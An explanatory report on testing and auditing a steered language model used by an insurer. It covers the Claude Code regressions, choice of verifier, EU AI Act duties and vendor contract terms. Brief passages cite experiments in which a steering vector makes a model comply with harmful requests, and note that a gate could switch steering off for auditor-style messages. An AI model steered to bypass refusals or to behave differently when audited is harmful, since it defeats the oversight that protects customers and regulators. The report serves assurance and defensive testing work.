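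In 2026, Anthropic tried to make a wordy new model more concise by telling Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final response. It tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline in results. After users complained about Claude Code more generally, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed that the instruction caused a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed it.

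A drop of that size is easy to miss. If correct resolution fell from 90 to 87 percent, and the insurer tested the old and new versions on separate random samples, it would need about 1,800 questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would usually need fewer if it asked both versions the same questions.

The software fault that deleted reasoning made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The fault passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it occurred only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change in how the software displayed reasoning also hid the fault in most sessions. The insurer's test conversations should include some that a customer resumes after a long break.

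Anthropic deliberately lowered the default for reasoning after its tests showed slightly worse answers but much shorter waits. It considered this worthwhile until users said they preferred better answers. The mistake was in the requirement, so more testing of the model wouldn't have revealed that preference.

These changes affected different users at different times, so the resulting complaints seemed vague and inconsistent. Anthropic said it initially had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation, and that its own use and tests didn't reproduce the problems. It has since promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue measuring the effect of each line, and have more staff use the public version. It also promised to test changes that might make the model less capable for longer and release them gradually.

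User reports led Anthropic to the faults, but a smaller company can't count on receiving enough reports. A fault in 1 percent of the insurer's 5,000 monthly conversations would affect 50 customers a month. If one in 20 complained, the insurer would receive two or three complaints, which its staff could easily mistake for ordinary dissatisfaction.

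## Who verifies, and what law and auditing require

In the incidents above, the company that changed the system also decided whether the change was good enough. The insurer could do the same, or give the decision to people with less at stake. Its choice affects the test results, because verifiers differ in what they can see and which result they would prefer.

### Four possible verifiers

| Verifier | What they can see | What they would prefer to find | What they are best placed to check |
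|---|---|---|---|
| The team that set the steering | Everything, including failed and abandoned settings | A pass, because they want to launch | All the requirements, during development |
| A separate internal group | Everything, if managers give them access | Faults, if managers reward them for finding faults | All the requirements, especially correct resolution |
| The model or steering vendor | Their own product, and whatever the insurer shares | A pass, because they want to keep the customer | Refusals by the unsteered model, and whether the software applies the vector as configured |
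| An outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Enough faults to look thorough, but not so many that the client leaves | Proper and wrongful refusals, and tone if they have a rubric |

The steering team has to do most of the testing, since nobody else can compare dozens of settings as they are built. Its members also know where the assistant is fragile. But honest people can still favor their own work when a case is unclear. Suppose the team rates 400 replies to upset policyholders and finds 354 clear passes, 40 clear failures and six borderline cases. The score is 88.5 percent if the borderline replies fail, but reaches the required 90 percent if they pass.

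A separate internal group has no stake in those six replies, provided it reports to a different manager. If both groups report to the executive who promised a launch date, they will feel the same pressure. The insurer's claims-quality staff would be a natural choice because they already know what a correct answer looks like.

Vendors know their own products well and may have seen the same fault at other customers. However, the developer of an open-weight model may not know that the insurer uses it, and no vendor can tell whether a reply about storm damage matches the insurer's policy. An outside auditor also has difficulty checking replies against the policy, but can draw on experience of attacks on other companies' assistants.

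### Why tests of the original model are not enough

A vendor's safety results apply to the model with the vendor's own prompts and settings. Li and colleagues showed in experiments that a steering vector can make a model comply with harmful requests far more often. Even if the vendor's figures are accurate, they don't cover the steered model.

The vendor's results are still useful for choosing a model, but they can't replace the acceptance test, and neither can results for other parts of the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set the sensitivity of an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may then perform worse, although it hasn't changed, because its makers tested it with the old scores.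 Similarly, a supplier that improves the insurer's search of claim records could change what the steered model reads, and so what it tells customers.

### What an auditor can learn from replies alone

An auditor who can only send messages and read replies can measure refusals, courtesy and, with an answer key, correct resolution. This kind of audit is worth having because customers experience these things. But the auditor can't identify the vector from replies alone. In the two-number example from the start, the vector (3, −1) at α = 1 and the vector (6, −2) at α = 0.5 both add (3, −1) to every activation. The replies would be the same, so the auditor couldn't tell which file was in use, however many questions they asked.

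That ambiguity is harmless in itself, but others matter more. Two vectors could produce equally good replies to 400 English messages but behave differently in Spanish. A gate could turn the vector off for the kind of message the auditor happens to send. The insurer could change the setup the day after the audit. More access lets the auditor rule out some of these possibilities.

| Access | What the auditor can establish |
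|---|---|
| Messages and replies only | Pass rates for whatever was running at the time |
| Also the settings and file hashes | Whether the tested setup is the one that serves customers |
| Also the ability to change α | Which failures the vector causes, and whether nearby strengths are worse |
| Also the vector, its examples and the activations | Whether the examples really produce that vector, and which side effects to test for |

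An auditor with full access still can't establish that a steering vector is safe by inspecting it, because neither its name nor its similarity to the refusal direction reliably indicates safety. The files help the auditor choose tests and explain failures, but the decision to pass or fail depends on the model's replies.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role, and a company can have more than one role. The European Commission (2025) notes that a company that builds another company's model into a system and puts that system into service may be the system's provider. An insurer that combines an open-weight model with its own prompt, steering vector and claims database fits this description. The insurer is also the deployer, because it uses the system in its business.

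| Role | Main duties | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training content | The model's developer |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks and data, document the system, allow for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and complete a conformity assessment | The insurer, if it builds such a system |
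| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The insurer, if it uses such a system |

A conformity assessment is a formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. These include assessing risk and setting prices for people's life and health insurance, but not answering questions about claims, so the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act would require the insurer to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system, but it wouldn't require the acceptance test. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and insurance, still apply.

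The Act also does not generally require an outside verifier. For most uses in Annex III, including insurance pricing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly where other product-safety laws already require them, as for many medical devices.

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, they will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The first date is 16 months later than originally set, and the second is 12 months later.

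Companies that build on a free model may also receive less information about it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of open-source models may be exempt from documenting them for downstream companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Commission's guidelines exclude some downloadable models from this exemption, such as those whose licenses forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users.

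### When a deployer becomes the provider

A company that buys a finished system can take on the provider's duties by changing it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, lists three ways in which this can happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
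- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these requires no technical change. If the insurer bought a general-purpose assistant and used it to price life insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it didn't change the prompt or the weights.

Steering is more likely to raise questions about substantial modification. Schnurr explains that this is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under EU guidance on product rules, companies needn't repeat tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. But steering has so many side effects that a company would have to test a behavior to show that it was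 unaffected.

Schnurr describes several cases where the law is unclear, such as when a company adjusts a recruitment system's scoring weights through settings the vendor provides, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. The first case is much like changing α, since the system's risks may shift although no code or training data has changed. He proposes that regulators list typical changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight. His examples include revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities" and changed safety thresholds, but not activation steering. The proposals come from a think tank whose supporters include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and the Commission was still working on its own guidelines when he wrote.

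The word "foreseen" lets providers plan for some changes. The provider of a steered high-risk system could ask for an assessment that covers steering strengths from 1.5 to 2.5, with test results across that range. A later move from 2 to 2.2 would then be a foreseen change. Schnurr points out that the breadth of the first assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. A broad range costs more to test, and testing only the two ends would not be enough, since behavior can be irregular between them.

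When a company becomes the new provider, Article 25 requires the original one to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A 2026 amendment added these details. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the insurer should look for such a statement before buying.

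### The threshold for modifying a general-purpose model

The rules above concern systems. A company that modifies a general-purpose model might also become the provider of a new model, which carries separate duties. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't say who is responsible in that case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to address this.

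Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indication of this. A modifier is likely to count as the provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

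A rough calculation shows how far steering is from this threshold. The guidelines estimate the training computing of a language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, they get about 7.5 × 10²² operations, and a third of that is 2.5 × 10²². Suppose a company makes a steering vector for this model from 200 answers of 300 tokens each, or 60,000 tokens in all. The model only has to read them, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token instead of 6:

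2 × 3.8 billion × 60,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ operations

The threshold is about 50 million times as large, and most fine-tuning also falls far below it. The computing used to make the vector may not even count towards the threshold, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, and making a steering vector updates none of them. The guidelines don't mention steering, so this is an inference from their definition.

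A company that steers a model will therefore almost never become its provider under this test. That keeps the burden on small companies low, but the test measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, but a smaller one may also do so. The experiments on refusals show that a vector that takes little effort to make can have a large effect on safety.

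Because the guidelines call the threshold "indicative", a change that used little compute but greatly increased a model's systemic risk could, in principle, still make the modifier a provider. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers only when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document binds the courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It also says that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that its approach may change.

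If the insurer falls below the threshold, it has not become the provider of a *model*, but it may still be the provider of the *system*. The rule on substantial modification has no minimum amount of computing.

### Outside auditors under the American accord

In the United States, six large AI companies have promised to use outside auditors. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

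The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

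The accord concerns companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and its published commitments don't extend to changes their customers make. An auditor might confirm that Google's controls work without seeing a steering vector that an insurer added to one of Google's open-weight models. If the insurer uses a model from a company that didn't sign, such as Alibaba, the accord doesn't cover even the original model. A deployer should therefore not treat these audits as evidence about its own operating point.

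Auditing of this kind is also new. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls the accord's reliance on auditors a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could profit from stricter rules for auditors, but the concern is reasonable. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and says it will take this into account when enforcing the rules.

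### Certificates, pilots and insurance

Companies already sell outside assurance to ordinary deployers. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organization's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for improvement. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place, but it doesn't give a pass rate for any model. Two insurers could both be certified even if one's assistant refused 99 percent of prohibited requests and the other's refused 90 percent, as long as each insurer followed its own documented process.

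The certificate can still help with steering because many of the failures described earlier were process failures. An auditor could ask whether the insurer's change procedure covers vectors, strengths and prompts as well as new weights, and who can override the steering strength for a single request. The insurer would need other evidence that its customers get courteous and accurate replies.

In the first half of 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pairs tested complete applications instead of models alone. The pilot's main lessons were to decide which risks matter in each setting, not to expect suitable test data to exist, to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and to use judge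 models with caution.

These lessons apply to the insurer, because a general collection of harmful requests would contain few about exaggerating a burst pipe. The insurer and its tester would have to write those requests together. The pilot shows that such partnerships are workable, but it didn't compare outside testers with the deployers' own staff, so it doesn't show that the outsiders found faults a good internal group would have missed.

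Some insurance schemes also depend on tests of deployed behavior. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a review of controls with technical testing at least every three months, and the company links certification to insurance. Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Deployers have a financial reason to keep good test records under such a policy, because they can't show that the rate of correct resolution has fallen from 90 percent without evidence that it was once 90. But a quarterly test provides little evidence about a steering vector that someone changes the following week, and a payment after a failure doesn't help the customer who received bad advice.

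### Outside verification or internal testing

People who favor outside verification point mainly to incentives, since an outside auditor doesn't lose a bonus if the launch is late. Customers and regulators also have more reason to believe a result from someone who didn't build the assistant. And outsiders think of different tests, as the team with the patronizing training chatbot found.

The argument for internal testing is that the insurer knows its policies and customers, can inspect every file, and can test a new setting the same afternoon. An outside audit covers one operating point at one time. If the insurer changes the prompt twice a month, it can't bring in an auditor for each change. An auditor is also less independent when the insurer chooses it, pays it and decides what it may see.

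An audit costs less if the auditor checks a sample instead of repeating the whole test. Suppose the insurer's raters wrongly passed 5 percent of the replies they approved. An auditor who rated 59 of the approved replies, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. At three minutes each, this would take about three hours. To check safety, the auditor could write 149 new prohibited requests, the minimum for the insurer's 2 percent limit. Writing them would take days rather than months.

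Confidential files can stay on the insurer's premises if the auditor works on the insurer's own machines, under a confidentiality agreement, and takes away only the hashes and the results.

Domain knowledge is the strongest argument for verifying in-house, but it is a reason to give the work to the claims department rather than the steering team. An outside auditor can use answers that claims staff wrote in advance, but would have to rely on the insurer's judgment where several answers are acceptable.

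Given these differences, the insurer would probably do best to have a separate internal group run the acceptance test for every new operating point. It could bring in an auditor before the first launch and after major changes, such as a new model. The auditor could focus on refusals, where mistakes do the most harm and knowledge of claims matters least. No study has compared these arrangements for steered models, so this advice rests on ordinary practice in testing and auditing. A small company without a separate group could have the staff who will deal with the assistant's mistakes do the final ratings.

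### What a contract could say

Many of these checks depend on a vendor's help, which the insurer can secure only before it signs the contract. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt, and this exemption would cover many steering libraries. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts.

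Other deployers can ask for similar terms. The figures below are illustrative and apply to an insurer that rents a model or has another company host it.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What counts as a change | Any difference in weights, number format, tokenizer, serving software or default settings from the version listed in the contract |
| Notice | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and offers both versions throughout that time |
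| Urgent fixes | The vendor may make a security fix at once, but tells the insurer the same day |
| Testing | The insurer runs the acceptance test, and the vendor supplies known failure modes and a test account at no charge |
| Test cases | The vendor may not keep the insurer's final test cases or train on them |
| Unexplained changes | If an agreed statistical test indicates a change, the vendor explains it within two working days |
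| Rollback | The vendor keeps the old version for 90 days after a switch and restores it within an hour of a request |
| Auditors | The insurer's auditor has the same access as the insurer, under the same confidentiality rules |
| Remedies | After an unannounced change, the insurer can recover the cost of retesting or end the contract |

The notice period should be based on how long testing takes. If the insurer needs three working days to rebuild the vector and rerun the tests, five for people to rate a new set of final cases, and two for approval, one attempt takes ten working days. Two attempts take four weeks, so 30 days' notice allows for one failed attempt. The term on unexplained changes matters because vendors don't always announce updates. Without it, the insurer has no contractual basis for demanding anything from the vendor when a test result looks suspicious.

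Rollback time determines how many customers a fault reaches. The insurer has 5,000 conversations a month, or about 167 a day. A 24-hour rollback, like OpenAI's in April 2025, would expose all 167 to the fault, while a one-hour rollback would expose about seven.

A small customer may not be able to get all of this from a large vendor. It could instead choose a vendor that lets customers stay on a fixed version, or keep a second model that has already passed the test. An insurer that runs open weights on its own servers needs no permission to keep the old version, but it has no vendor to contact when the model behaves incorrectly. If it buys a steering vector from a specialist, the contract should require the specialist to provide the examples and code used to make the vector, so that the insurer can rebuild it if the specialist closes.

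A contract can divide the work and the cost, but it may not transfer the legal duties. Article 25 expressly allows the parties to reallocate the provider's obligations when a new name is put on a system, but it has no such provision for substantial modification or a change of purpose. An insurer that substantially modifies a high-risk system should therefore expect regulators to treat it as the provider, even if its contract makes the vendor responsible.
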